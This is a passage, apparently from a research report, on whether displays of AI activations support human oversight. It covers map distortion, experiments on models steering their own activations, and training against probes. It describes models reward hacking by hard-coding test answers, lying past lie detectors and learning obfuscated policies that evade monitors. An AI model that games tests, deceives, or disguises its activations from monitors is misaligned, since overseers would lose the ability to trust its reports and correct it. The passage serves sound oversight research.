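The flaw is large enough to change the ranking. ResNet-50 scored 83 percent and ViT-B/32 scored 80 percent, but ResNet-50 was 23 points above its own baseline, while ViT-B/32 was about 27 points above its own. An overseer who compared two displays by raw accuracy could likewise choose the worse one, because raw accuracy doesn't account for different baselines.

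Colin and colleagues therefore designed a task that viewers could not solve by eliminating a wrong answer. They first used a sparse autoencoder, a method that splits activations into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. For each feature, viewers saw a feature visualization, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heat maps of where in each photograph it was active. The viewers then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph.

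A computed heat map of the new photograph served as the answer key. The score depends on p, the percentage of the heat map that is less active than the clicked spot, and on m, the same percentage for a spot of average activity. For clicks on spots of above-average activity:

score = 50 + 50 × (p − m) / (100 − m)

If m is 70, a click on a spot more active than 94 percent of the image scores 90. A spot of average activity always scores 50, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. They analyzed responses from 377 people. In a second task, some of these people described features in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

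All six models were vision transformers. Two learned from labeled photographs, which is the older, supervised method. The other four were foundation models, which learn from large collections of data without such labels and which people then adapt to many tasks.

| Model | Type | Score for locating features (chance 50) | Viewers' confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86 | 3.61 |
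| ViT-S (smaller) | Supervised | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. When viewers described the features in words, their descriptions of the foundation models' features also fit the images less well and varied more from viewer to viewer. DINOv2 had the lowest score for locating features but the highest viewer confidence. This is dangerous for an overseer because confident viewers would have no reason to ask for a second check.

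Greater capability doesn't seem to be the cause, since the models' performance on three vision tasks didn't correlate significantly with these scores. The scores correlated much more strongly with locality, the degree to which a feature's activity is concentrated in one part of an image (a rank correlation of 0.91, though across only six models). DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, and people found its features easier to locate than DINOv2's. Developers may therefore be able to train a model so that its activations are easier to display.

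The study doesn't test feature visualizations on their own, because viewers always saw them with photographs and heat maps. Its answer key is also only an estimate of where a feature is active, although a second way of computing it gave broadly the same ranking of models. Viewers still scored well above chance for every model, so this kind of combined display does convey some real information about activations. It conveys less about some models than others, and viewers' confidence doesn't indicate which models those are.

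### How t-SNE and UMAP place points

A two-dimensional map shows which activations resemble each other, not what a unit responds to. In one typical use, *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* describes a 2026 UMAP map of activations from the second-to-last layer of an astronomy classifier. The classifier's developers used the map to look for misclassified images and doubtful labels.

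t-SNE treats the neighbor weights described earlier as probabilities, so p_ij is high if points i and j are close neighbors and almost zero if they aren't. A setting called perplexity controls roughly how many neighbors each point has. The algorithm then places all the points on a plane and computes matching probabilities q_ij from their distances there, using the function 1/(1 + d²), which falls off slowly as the distance d grows. It moves the points step by step to reduce the mismatch, which it measures by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

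KL = Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

This formula penalizes some errors more than others. Suppose two points have a probability of 0.10 in the data but only 0.01 on the map, because the map has placed two neighbors far apart. The pair adds 0.10 × ln 10, or about 0.23, to the mismatch. If the probabilities are reversed, because the map has placed two distant points close together, the pair contributes about −0.02. This second error still increases the mismatch indirectly, since the probabilities on the map must add up to 1 and a high value for one pair leaves less for others. But t-SNE mainly works to keep neighbors together. An overseer would often rather keep distant points apart, because the worst error is to put an abnormal activation among normal ones.

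*T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) presents many datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE fails to show. On these datasets, a lower value of the mismatch that t-SNE minimizes can come with a worse display of the clusters. Changing the settings or the optimization method didn't fix this.

UMAP links each data point to its nearest neighbors, with stronger links for closer ones. It then looks for a two-dimensional map that keeps linked points together and pushes unlinked points apart. The distance between two far-apart clusters on the map may therefore mean little.

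### The elephant and the reply

The most thorough argument about whether to trust such maps comes from single-cell genomics, which measures the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. Each cell's measurements, like an activation, form a long list of numbers, and biologists routinely use t-SNE and UMAP to display them. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) argued that biologists should stop relying on these maps to explore their data.

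They first checked whether the maps keep neighbors together. For each cell, they listed the 30 nearest neighbors in the full data and the 30 nearest on the map, then computed the Jaccard distance between the lists, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. The average was consistently above 0.7. At a distance of 0.7, the lists share about 14 of their 30 cells, so on a typical map, more than half of a cell's nearest neighbors weren't among its nearest neighbors in the full data.

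They also tested whether the maps correctly show how much two groups of cells overlap. In one version of a mouse embryo dataset, cells from two experimental conditions were well mixed, but the map made them look more separate. In another version, which differed only in how the researchers had scaled the numbers, some cells formed completely unmixed groups, but the map showed them as well mixed. An overseer who uses such a map to check whether activations from deceptive answers differ from those from honest answers could likewise see too much difference or too little.

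A live map can't be redrawn for every new activation, because all the other points would move. The natural solution is to make a reference map once and place each new activation on it. In another test, Chari and Pachter did this with a UMAP map of single-cell data. They placed points on it that were spread evenly at random through the high-dimensional space, and the points landed in a structure like that of the real cells. Random noise therefore looked much like ordinary data, although nobody had designed it to.

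Chari and Pachter's best-known demonstration is a map of cells shaped like an elephant. They made it with Picasso, a program they wrote that arranges cells in any shape the user chooses while trying to preserve the distances between them. For the elephant and for ordinary maps made with t-SNE and UMAP, they measured how well the distances between cell types correlate with those in the full data, and how well the map preserves the spread of cells within each type. On three datasets, the elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP on the distances between types, and better on the spread within them. They concluded that the shapes on ordinary maps are arbitrary too.

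Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these results but rejected the conclusion. Both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. Lause and colleagues added measures of what the two methods are meant to preserve. For each cell, they checked how well its ten nearest neighbors on the map predicted its type, and how many of those neighbors were also among its ten nearest in the full data.

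| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | Elephant and two-dimensional PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbors on the map predict the cell's type | Above 90% | Below 62% |
| Neighbors on the map are also neighbors in the full data | Above 15%, below 40% | Below 5% |

t-SNE and UMAP also drew the cell types as much more compact and separate islands. One possible objection is that biologists had defined the cell types by clustering the same data, which might favor maps that show clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore simulated a dataset in which they knew the true types, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated them.

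This reply refutes the elephant argument, because an ordinary map couldn't sort cells by type so much better than the elephant if it were just as arbitrary. But Lause and colleagues addressed only that argument, and their figures agree with Chari and Pachter's finding that most exact neighbors are lost. A cell's neighbors on the map are usually of the same type, but most aren't the cells it most resembles.

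The two sides differ on whether the maps lose information about types. Chari and Pachter predicted a cell's type less accurately from a map than from higher-dimensional data, while Lause and colleagues did about as well or better with the map. The two groups used partly different datasets and different numbers of neighbors, which may explain the difference. Lause and colleagues also found that the types looked much more separate on the map than they were in the full data. They suggest that the high-dimensional distances are unreliable and perhaps not worth preserving. That may be right for biologists who want to see cell types, but the extra separation could mislead an overseer, and it is the kind of exaggeration that the proofs about t-SNE show can happen.

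Both sides agree that maps distort distances and shouldn't be used for measurement. Lause and colleagues would still use maps to form hypotheses, including about outlying clusters, and then check these in the original data. The evidence supports this limited use for an overseer. A map will probably show a large group of activations of a known kind. Neither side tested whether a person could spot a single abnormal activation of an unknown kind. The loss of exact neighbors and the experiment with random points suggest that this would be much harder.

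### Tools that show a map's distortion

Since distortion is unavoidable, some researchers try to make it visible. The simplest way is to score the whole map. *Explainable Iterative Data Visualization Refinement via an LLM Agent* (2026) defines one such score, trustworthiness, based on how many of a point's nearest neighbors on the map aren't its neighbors in the original data. Another common score, continuity, reflects how well the map keeps original neighbors together, and there is a trade-off between the two. An overseer should care most about trustworthiness, because when it is low, dissimilar activations look like neighbors, whereas low continuity mainly produces false alarms. But both scores are averages, so they hardly change if one abnormal activation among 5,000 lands in a normal cluster.

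In *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă (2026) present software that shows the distortion at each point of a map by replacing the dot with an ellipse. The ellipse is large where the map stretches distances, small where it compresses them, and elongated where it stretches one direction more than another. In one test, they generated two clusters of 500 points, one ten times as wide as the other. UMAP drew them at about the same size, but the ellipses were smaller in the wide cluster, correctly showing that the map had compressed it. When a user hovers over a cluster, the software partly corrects the distortion there.

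The software also flags points whose original neighbors are far away on the map. Sankaran and colleagues tested this on a three-dimensional scan of a mammoth skeleton, whose true shape is easy to recognize. UMAP had flattened the skeleton and moved its left and right shoulders apart, and the software flagged 425 of the 10,000 points. On a map of 2,683 blood cells, it flagged 72.

They then remade the blood-cell map from random starting positions instead of UMAP's default ones. UMAP split one type of immune cell into groups on opposite sides of another cluster. The software showed that the two groups shared many neighbors, which viewers could not have seen from the positions of the dots. In a dataset of cells from hydra, a freshwater animal, a t-SNE perplexity of 80 exaggerated the gaps between common cell types. A perplexity of 500 showed more gradual transitions but scattered neighbors along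 the edge of the map. An overseer who wanted both kinds of information would need both maps.

These tools have limits as live safeguards. The flags depend on thresholds that the user chooses, and exploring the ellipses takes too long for someone who has only seconds to decide. Because the flags identify neighbors that the map has separated, they don't directly detect an abnormal point that the map has placed inside a normal cluster. An overseer could use the tools before deployment to choose a map and mark its unreliable regions.

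Another approach is to make the map many times and compare the results. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) describes displays that combine many runs so viewers can see which points and clusters stay in place. This would reveal an outlier that appears in only some runs. However, maps of some datasets are extremely stable even though they show noise, so a pattern that appears in every run may still not be real.

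Researchers can also change the data slightly and remake the map. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) does this and finds that t-SNE generally preserves neighborhoods better than UMAP, but that t-SNE's scores fall more sharply on a collection of newsgroup posts as the changes get larger. In a test with resampled data, the two methods had similar average trustworthiness, but distances on the UMAP maps varied much more. A map with a good average score can therefore still look different when the data changes slightly.

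### Faults that need no adversary

Some of the most striking results in this area required someone to interfere. Researchers had to alter a network to make its feature visualizations show unrelated pictures, and the elephant came from a program written to draw elephants. The faults in the table below, however, arose with ordinary networks, ordinary data and standard methods. Some would make an overseer miss a problem, while others would make an overseer suspect one that isn't there.

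| Fault | Likely effect on an overseer |
|---|---|
| The network processes a feature visualization differently from photographs | Wrong idea of what a unit responds to, which could cause either error |
| Viewers can hardly predict a unit's moderate activations from its feature visualization | Either error |
| Viewers feel confident about features they misunderstand | Missed problems, because nobody asks for a second check |
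| A fixed UMAP map gives random points the structure of ordinary data | Missed problems |
| A map mixes groups that are separate in the data | Missed problems |
| A map separates groups or neighbors that belong together | False alarms |

A display can look normal while the model is operating abnormally, even if the model has never been under pressure to hide anything. This makes deliberate hiding harder to recognize, because an overseer who discovers a missed problem can't tell from the display alone whether the model adapted to the display or the renderer failed.

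Overseers could measure viewers' ordinary error rate before relying on a display. They could mix activations from known failures with activations from harmless operation, have viewers judge them without knowing which are which, and include a group that sees no display. That last group matters because people in the experiments on feature visualizations got 60 percent right even without reference images. If viewers later missed a much larger share of problems than they did in this test, overseers would have some reason to suspect that the model had changed in ways the display doesn't show.

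## Experiments on whether models can change their activations on request

A model that had never trained against a display of its activations could still look normal on one if it could adjust those activations while running. It would have to do this without a matching change in its text, which would reveal the adjustment. Researchers have tested simpler versions of this by telling language models to shift a score computed from their activations, or to think about one thing while writing about another. Models can do some of this, mainly when the instruction names the target in words.

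### Neurofeedback for a language model

In human neurofeedback, a person watches a signal computed from their own brain activity and tries to change it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, adapted the method to Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used half of a set of 1,200 short descriptions of moral and immoral behavior to choose directions, and the other half for the experiments. A direction is a set of weights, as in a linear probe, and the score along it is the weighted sum of the activations.

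One direction came from a linear probe that separates moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, numbered from most to least by how much of the variation in the activations they account for. For each sentence, Li and colleagues averaged the activations at one layer over its tokens and computed the average's score along one direction. Sentences that scored above the median got the label 1, and the rest got 0.

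The prompt listed up to 256 sentences with their labels. It told the model that the labels reflected the activation of its "brain", but not which direction they came from. One of three tasks followed:

- **Reporting:** the model predicts the label of a new sentence.
- **Explicit control:** the model writes a new sentence that should earn a given label.
- **Implicit control:** the model gets a label to aim for, but the researchers supply the sentence, so only the activations can change.

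To measure control, the researchers compared the scores when the model was aiming for 1 with the scores when it was aiming for 0, using Cohen's d:

d = (mean score for 1 − mean score for 0) / standard deviation

The standard deviation here is the typical spread of scores within each group. If the means are 3 and 1 and the standard deviation is 4, d is 0.5, and the two groups overlap heavily. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, a randomly chosen score from the first group is higher than one from the second about 64 percent of the time. With a d of 2, that rises to about 92 percent.

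Control increased with the number of examples. It was strongest for the moral direction, weaker for the early principal components and weakest for the late ones. It was generally stronger in deeper layers and larger models, and stronger in Llama than in Qwen models of similar size. Implicit control followed the same pattern but was much weaker, and close to zero in the early layers. In explicit control, the largest Llama model sometimes pushed the moral score beyond its usual range.

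### Choosing the words or changing the activations

Explicit control is the weaker evidence because the words the model writes can produce the effect by themselves. If most of the sentences labeled 1 are about kindness, the model can write another sentence about kindness, and its activations will score high because it is processing kind words. A person who had read the examples could write a sentence that worked just as well.

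In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested this by having one model write sentences while they measured the activations of another. The writing model received the resulting score after each sentence and was instructed to raise or lower it over 20 turns. The experiment used 42 kinds of score, most designed to have no obvious relation to the text. On the scale used, 98 percent of ordinary sentences fall within a 100-point range.

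Compared with sessions that showed random scores, Google's Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points in the instructed direction, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B moved its own by 11. But their sentences moved other models' scores by similar amounts. When two less successful writers supplied the sentences, Gemma's and Qwen's scores hardly changed. They should have changed if the models were adjusting how they processed each sentence, so at least part of the apparent control came from learning which sentences raise the score. Choosing sentences this way also changes what a display shows, but an overseer can see the change in the text too.

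Implicit control rules out this explanation because the researchers choose the sentence. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) point out another possible explanation in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. After many examples about kindness and an instruction to imitate them, the model may already be preparing a kind sentence when the researchers insert a different one. Traces of the planned sentence could then raise the moral score. If so, the result shouldn't worry an overseer much, because the display would be correctly revealing a sentence the model had planned but not written.

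Aoki and colleagues gave their models no labeled examples. The models had to repeat one sentence for 50 turns and maximize a score from 0 to 100 without being told what it measured. The score came from a linear probe for sentiment, moral acceptability or truth. In the first version, a higher probe output raised the score, in the second it lowered the score, and in the third the score was random. For sentiment at the middle layer, the probe output rose in all three versions, even when this lowered the score. The rise in the first version therefore doesn't show that the models had learned to control the probe output.

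The researchers compared the two non-random versions on the probe's output and on the model's own classification of the sentence, across four models, three datasets and five layers. Of these 120 comparisons, 45 showed a significant difference in the expected direction. But every effect was small (below 0.5 on Cohen's d or its equivalent for proportions), and the results varied a lot between models and datasets.

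Baldelli and colleagues also ran a test in which they inserted the same fixed reply for 30 turns, so that sessions with the same instruction differed only in the scores the model saw. Seven of their ten models showed no control. In the other three, the scores under the instructions to raise and to lower them differed by 0.4 points for Gemma-4-31B, 1.1 for Qwen3.6-27B and 1.8 for Qwen3.5-27B. So some models can slightly change their activations without choosing the words, but a viewer would probably not notice the difference if words were colored by such a score on a 100-point scale.

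Another test used sentences that safety probes flag, such as false statements for a truthfulness probe. On average over six probes, none of the eight models tested lowered the score as instructed, even when the prompt named what the probe detects. The score of the same sentence also drifted by tens of points over a session, whether the feedback was real or random. This drift is a bigger problem for a display than deliberate control by the model, because a viewer who compared a word's color early and late in a conversation could see a large change unrelated to hiding.

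### A few dozen directions, imprecisely aimed

An instruction to change activations along one direction may also change them along others. To measure this, Li and colleagues divided the effect on the target direction by the average effect across directions, ignoring signs, and called the ratio control precision. For example, if a prompt that targets one principal component produces a d of 0.6 on it and an average d of 0.3 across all components, its precision is 2. A precision below 1 means the prompt affects its target less than the average direction.

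In Llama-3.1-8B, precision averaged above 1 for components 1 to 32 and below 1 for components 128 to 512. Li and colleagues infer that the model can control a space of 32 to 128 dimensions. That is about 1 to 3 percent of the full space, since the model computes 4,096 activations per token at each layer.

The estimate is rough because it depends on a threshold of 1, which the researchers chose for convenience, and because they tested no component between 32 and 128. They also computed the components from only 600 sentences, too few to estimate the later ones well. And a model that could move its activations along a late component may still fail because it can't work out from the labels what to aim for.

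In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found evidence of a similar split using a quite different method. They built a tool that lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later. They conclude that models can report and modulate a small set of their representations on instruction, but not the much larger volume of their other processing.

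The off-target effects were substantial, and they were larger relative to the target effect in implicit control than in explicit control. Early components even tended to move less when prompts targeted them than when prompts targeted other directions. This helps an overseer. A two-dimensional plot leaves out thousands of directions, but a model that can deliberately move only a few dozen, with side effects on the rest, would find it hard to change the hidden directions without disturbing the visible ones.

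Li and colleagues suggest that monitors should read directions in activation space that models control poorly. A display of these directions may be hard for people to use, because the directions tend to account for little variation and have no clear meaning.

### Told not to think about aquariums

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave Anthropic's Claude models plain instructions instead of scores. Each prompt asked the model to write a given sentence and, while writing it, either to think about an unrelated word such as "aquariums" or not to think about it. The earlier remark that Claude can think about a topic without mentioning it is based on this experiment.

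Lindsey had already recorded a direction for each word from the model's activations when it was about to discuss that word. Lindsey then measured how closely the activations during the sentence pointed along this direction, using the directions of other unrelated words as a baseline. Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. But in most models, the word's representation stayed above the baseline even when the model was told not to think about it.

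Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as the direct instruction. Prompts that only mentioned the word in a positive or negative phrase had a much weaker effect or none. The gap between the instructions to think and not to think about the word usually appeared in the second half of the layers. In Claude Opus 4.1, the word's representation fell to the baseline by the last layer, so representing the word in earlier layers did not push the model toward writing it.

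Telling a model to avoid a topic seems to bring the topic into its activations, and an overseer could benefit from this trace of attempted suppression. Gurnee and colleagues noticed a related trace, the word "damn", in their readout when a model failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have.

In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) tried the task on 25 open-weight models, using ten concepts such as bread. They compared each result with the same model copying the same sentence without any instruction about the concept. The first two columns of numbers below show how far the concept's score moved in the instructed direction at the most favorable layer, divided by the ordinary spread of scores across sentences. The third shows how well the score followed a request for intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4, and a value of 1.00 means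 the scores were perfectly ordered.

| Model | Told to think about it | Told not to think about it | Ordering of intensities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3-Coder 480B | 10.93 | −0.35 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.38 | 1.45 | 0.70 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had the best overall score, and newer models often did worse than older ones in the same family. For most models, an instruction not to think about a concept left it only about as weak as when the prompt never mentioned it. For Qwen 3-Coder, the concept ended up slightly stronger than that, which is why its figure is negative. Models could also concentrate a concept at the beginning, middle or end of the sentence, most reliably at the end, but none could confine it to a layer named in the instruction.

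Copying a sentence is easy, so Kowalski and colleagues also had Gemma 3 27B factor polynomials while thinking about a concept. The effect weakened a little as the problems got harder, and the model solved as many problems as it did without being told to think about the concept. It seems that a model can control its activations in this way while working on a harder task.

When models were told to suppress a concept, four kinds of automated monitor, including a natural language autoencoder, mostly did not report it. The monitors may have been accurate, because the task didn't require the concept. For example, a model can copy a sentence about finding a seat on a crowded bus without using the concept of bread, so a description of its activations needn't mention bread. An overseer should worry about a model that uses a concept in its work while the monitor fails to report it, and neither Lindsey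 nor Kowalski and colleagues tested that.

In a forum comment, the researcher agastya pointed out that the stronger signal for bread may partly encode the fact that bread matters to the instruction. If so, the model would be representing its task, as it does with any prompt, and a display that showed bread would again be correct.

### Whether control needs self-knowledge

A model would need some information about its own activations to correct a display that looked odd. Researchers disagree about whether experiments have shown that models have this information. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), found that researchers also don't share a definition of metacognition, which roughly means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking.

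Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, reexamined the reporting task from the neurofeedback experiment. They trained simple classifiers on the model's representations of the input words before its first layer. These classifiers predicted the principal-component labels at least as well as the model did, so the model could have succeeded without using its later activations. They also shuffled the moral and immoral labels before training the probe, which produced a direction with no particular meaning. When the model reported scores along this direction, its accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common answer. They argue that the control experiments have the same weakness, since a model could be picking up the meaning of the examples.

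In the other disputed experiments, researchers add a concept's direction to a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time under the best settings. Singh and colleagues added a case in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but didn't alter its activations. The open-weight models that had passed Lindsey's test often reported an injected thought in this case too. They couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart even when given both as possible answers.

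Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that two large open-weight models could often detect an injected concept without being able to identify it. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B detected up to 54 percent of injections, but it named the right concept at most 14 percent of the time. Of its wrong guesses, 75 percent were "apple". If this holds more widely, a model may detect that its activations are unusual but lack the information needed to make them look normal.

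But poor introspection doesn't rule out control over activations. An instruction to write about cats changes a model's activations whether or not the model monitors them, and Lindsey notes that the experiment with aquariums may not require introspection. The skeptical results do make it less likely that a model checks how its activations look and then corrects them. An overseer would still have to consider cruder changes, such as a model weakening its representation of a concept because it was instructed to.

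### From one direction to a whole display

How easily a model could manipulate a display depends partly on how many directions the display shows. Text colored by a single probe shows only one, so a model that controlled that direction would control every color on the screen. If the probe detects something with an ordinary name, such as sentiment, the model can also be told in words what to change. This makes colored text the display most vulnerable to the abilities in these experiments, although the models did badly at lowering a safety probe's score for a sentence that the probe flagged.

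Pixel art like Furuichi and Tan's is harder to control than a single named direction. Each picture depends on a whole layer's activations, and its squares have no names that an instruction could use. A model that changed a few directions would probably disturb other parts of the picture, so control over one named direction is weak evidence of control over the whole picture. However, the model would only have to remove whatever a viewer would find odd, and a viewer may overlook many of the unintended changes.

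Overseers can also choose which layers to display. A display that covers many layers should be harder to influence than one that covers only a deep layer, because models had weak control over the early layers in several of these experiments and none could target a single layer. However, Gurnee and colleagues found their readouts noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the network, so displaying the layers that models control least may give a human viewer little information.

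No model in these experiments saw a display of its activations or had its own reason to change them. The neurofeedback models received labels or scores, and the others received an instruction that anyone reading the prompt would notice. The researchers used only prompts and didn't train any model to control its activations. Many of the models were also small or are now old, so the results are best read as a minimum for how well models can control their activations.

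Overseers could test a particular display more directly by keeping the text the same, telling the model to make its display look ordinary, and showing it the result after each attempt. They could then ask viewers to distinguish these sessions from ones without the instruction. The task would need to require the model to use the concept it is supposed to hide. Otherwise, the display might look normal because the model isn't using the concept.

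## Experiments on training models under a monitor

Training, unlike prompting, changes a model's weights and therefore everything a display can show, so a model that couldn't adjust its activations on request might still come to look normal through training. The experiments on this have used automated probes, not human viewers, and give only indirect evidence about people.

### How a verdict becomes training pressure

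Developers can add a probe's score to the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) does this with probes that detect harmful or dishonest answers. For a single linear probe, the loss is essentially:

loss = max(0, 1 + z) + β × KL

Here z is the probe's weighted sum, w · h + b. In practice, the max term is computed for each token and then averaged over the answer. It is 1.5 for a token with a z of 0.5, and 0 for a token with a z of −1 or lower. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's, and β sets the weight of this term in the loss. Training backpropagates the gradient of the loss through the probe and into the model.

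The results depended on whether the researchers kept the probe fixed during training. With fixed probes for harmfulness, the probe's part of the loss fell to zero, but the models' answers to 100 harmful prompts still scored above 0.40 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. Text colored by those probes would have turned white even though the models still helped with harmful requests. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, harmfulness fell substantially, although much of the improvement came from garbled text and the models almost never refused outright. In a separate test of honesty, training with updated probes raised one model's score from 0.47 to as much as 0.75, and its answers stayed coherent.

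In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each task, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Developers can subtract the probe's score from the reward:

reward = task reward − α × probe score − β × KL

The gradient no longer passes through the probe. The score only affects how strongly training encourages or discourages an answer as a whole.

A monitor can also affect training through the people who rate a model's answers. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, simulated labelers who compared a truthful answer with a deceptive one while a probe flagged suspected lies. The labelers preferred an unflagged lie to the truth about 73 percent of the time, but rarely preferred a flagged one. A reward model learned to predict these choices and then graded the model's new answers. Cundy and Gleave point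 out that simply giving labelers a probe-based alarm has the same effect. Showing them colored text would too, even if developers intended it only as information.

When the probe caught fewer than about 70 percent of lies, reinforcement learning produced models that lied in more than 85 percent of their answers. When the probe caught 95 percent, one model lied in 8 percent of its answers. Training only on fixed pairs of answers, rather than on new answers the model tried, kept lying below 25 percent at realistic detection rates. A display that misses three lies in ten may therefore be useful for watching a finished model but dangerous to use in training, because training rewards the lies it misses.

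However, the probe was still somewhat useful. In one model that lied in 93 percent of its answers, nearly all the answers scored below the threshold used in training, but many scored well above truthful ones. An overseer who saw the scores, not just the flags, could have noticed this.

Shire and Kim (2026) note in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that researchers have trained language models to evade activation probes, including probes not used in the training.

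### Discarding models that look bad

Developers who keep a display out of the loss and the reward may still use it to decide which model to release. The forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which 10 percent of training recipes produce an aligned model (roughly, one that does what its developers intend), and a test correctly classifies 90 percent of aligned models and 90 percent of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass. Developers who discard each model that fails and try another random recipe until one passes will therefore get an aligned model half the time.

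Now suppose they penalize failing the test during training, and that any misaligned model needs only a tiny change to pass. According to the post, the share of aligned models would probably stay near 10 percent, because training would make the tiny change and leave the misalignment alone. This prediction rests on an intuition about how training behaves, whereas the 50 percent figure follows directly from the assumptions. The honest models in Cundy and Gleave's experiment show that a penalty can do better.

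Those assumptions are generous. If only 1 percent of recipes work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, discarding failures raises the chance of an aligned model to about 2 percent. One commenter added that recipes probably succeed or fail together, which makes further attempts less valuable. Developers also look for the cause of an odd display and change the next recipe accordingly, rather than picking recipes at random. The verdicts therefore guide their search much as a penalty would, but more slowly.

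An overseer should therefore check how many earlier versions failed the display test. A long run of failures suggests that few training recipes produce aligned models, so the version that finally passed is more likely to have passed by mistake. A second test would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first's. In the example, about 8 of the 9 aligned models and 1 of the 9 misaligned ones would also pass the second test, so about 90 percent of the remaining models would be aligned. But two displays of the same activations probably share many errors, so the gain would be smaller.

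### A coding task that rewards cheating

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) studied what a probe penalty does when cheating arises naturally. The researchers gave models programming problems and showed them the test each program had to pass. One problem asks for the sum of the cubes of the first n odd numbers, and its test checks that the answer for n = 2 is 28. An honest program computes n²(2n² − 1), but a dishonest one that always returns 28 earns the same reward, even though it is wrong for n = 3, where the sum is 153. The researchers withheld other tests to detect hard-coded answers.

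The researchers trained their linear probes on ordinary chat rather than code. In each training example, the model states something true or false, such as that the sky is blue or green. Next come a question about whether it answered truthfully and the reply "Yes", which the researchers fill in. The probe reads the activations at that "Yes", which is a lie in half the examples. Before reinforcement learning, these probes also distinguished hard-coded programs from honest ones well.

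During training, the reward combined the test result, a penalty from the probe and a KL penalty. Afterwards, the researchers ran the probe on the trained model and on the original model as it processed the same text. The two readings and the hidden tests distinguish four outcomes:

| Outcome | Does the program cheat? | Probe on the trained model | Probe on the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | No | No flag | No flag |
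| Blatant deception | Yes | Flag | Flag |
| Obfuscated activations | Yes | No flag | Flag |
| Obfuscated policy | Yes | No flag | No flag |

With obfuscated activations, the same text no longer triggers the probe because training has changed the model's internal processing. An overseer can detect this by comparing the probe's readings on the original and trained models, which is a good reason to keep the original model and its display. An obfuscated policy is harder to detect because the model has learned to write text that the probe misses even on the original model. Both readings look the same as they would for an honest policy, so only the hidden tests, or someone reading the program, can tell an obfuscated policy from an honest one.

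Adding the probe penalty produced obfuscated policies in some runs. But models became more honest as the researchers increased the probe and KL penalties, and with a KL coefficient of 0.1 and a deception probe they reliably got honest models. These models did about as well as models trained without any incentive to hard-code, and *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a July 2026 review of this research, reports that this held for all four models studied. The researchers write in the conference abstract that sufficiently strong penalties "reliably yield" honest policies, but in the version on the website of FAR.AI, where Taufeeque works, they write that such penalties "can yield" them.

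An example with invented numbers shows why both penalties matter. Suppose a program earns 1 point for passing the test and loses 2 if it is flagged. An honest program that passes gets 1 point, a flagged cheat gets −1, and a cheat that the probe misses gets 1. The probe penalty makes flagged cheating score lower than honesty, but undetected cheating still scores the same as honesty. If undetected cheating moves the model further from its original behavior, say 5 units of KL instead of 1, then a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 reduces the cheat's reward to 0.5 and the honest program's to 0.9. This works only if the original model is fairly honest and an honest answer can earn the reward. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that strong KL penalties are practical for the largest models, whose developers have been using weaker and weaker ones.

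The researchers also proved that the penalty gives training no direct reason to disguise activations. In the reinforcement learning methods now common for language models, the update for a sampled answer is proportional to:

(reward − average reward) × gradient of log p(answer)

The probe's score affects the first factor, which is a single number. The second factor determines how to change the model's weights to make the answer more or less likely, and it doesn't depend on the probe. Training therefore makes a flagged answer less likely, but the formula has no term for producing the same answer with different activations. Activations can still change as a side effect.

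### Activations drift without a penalty

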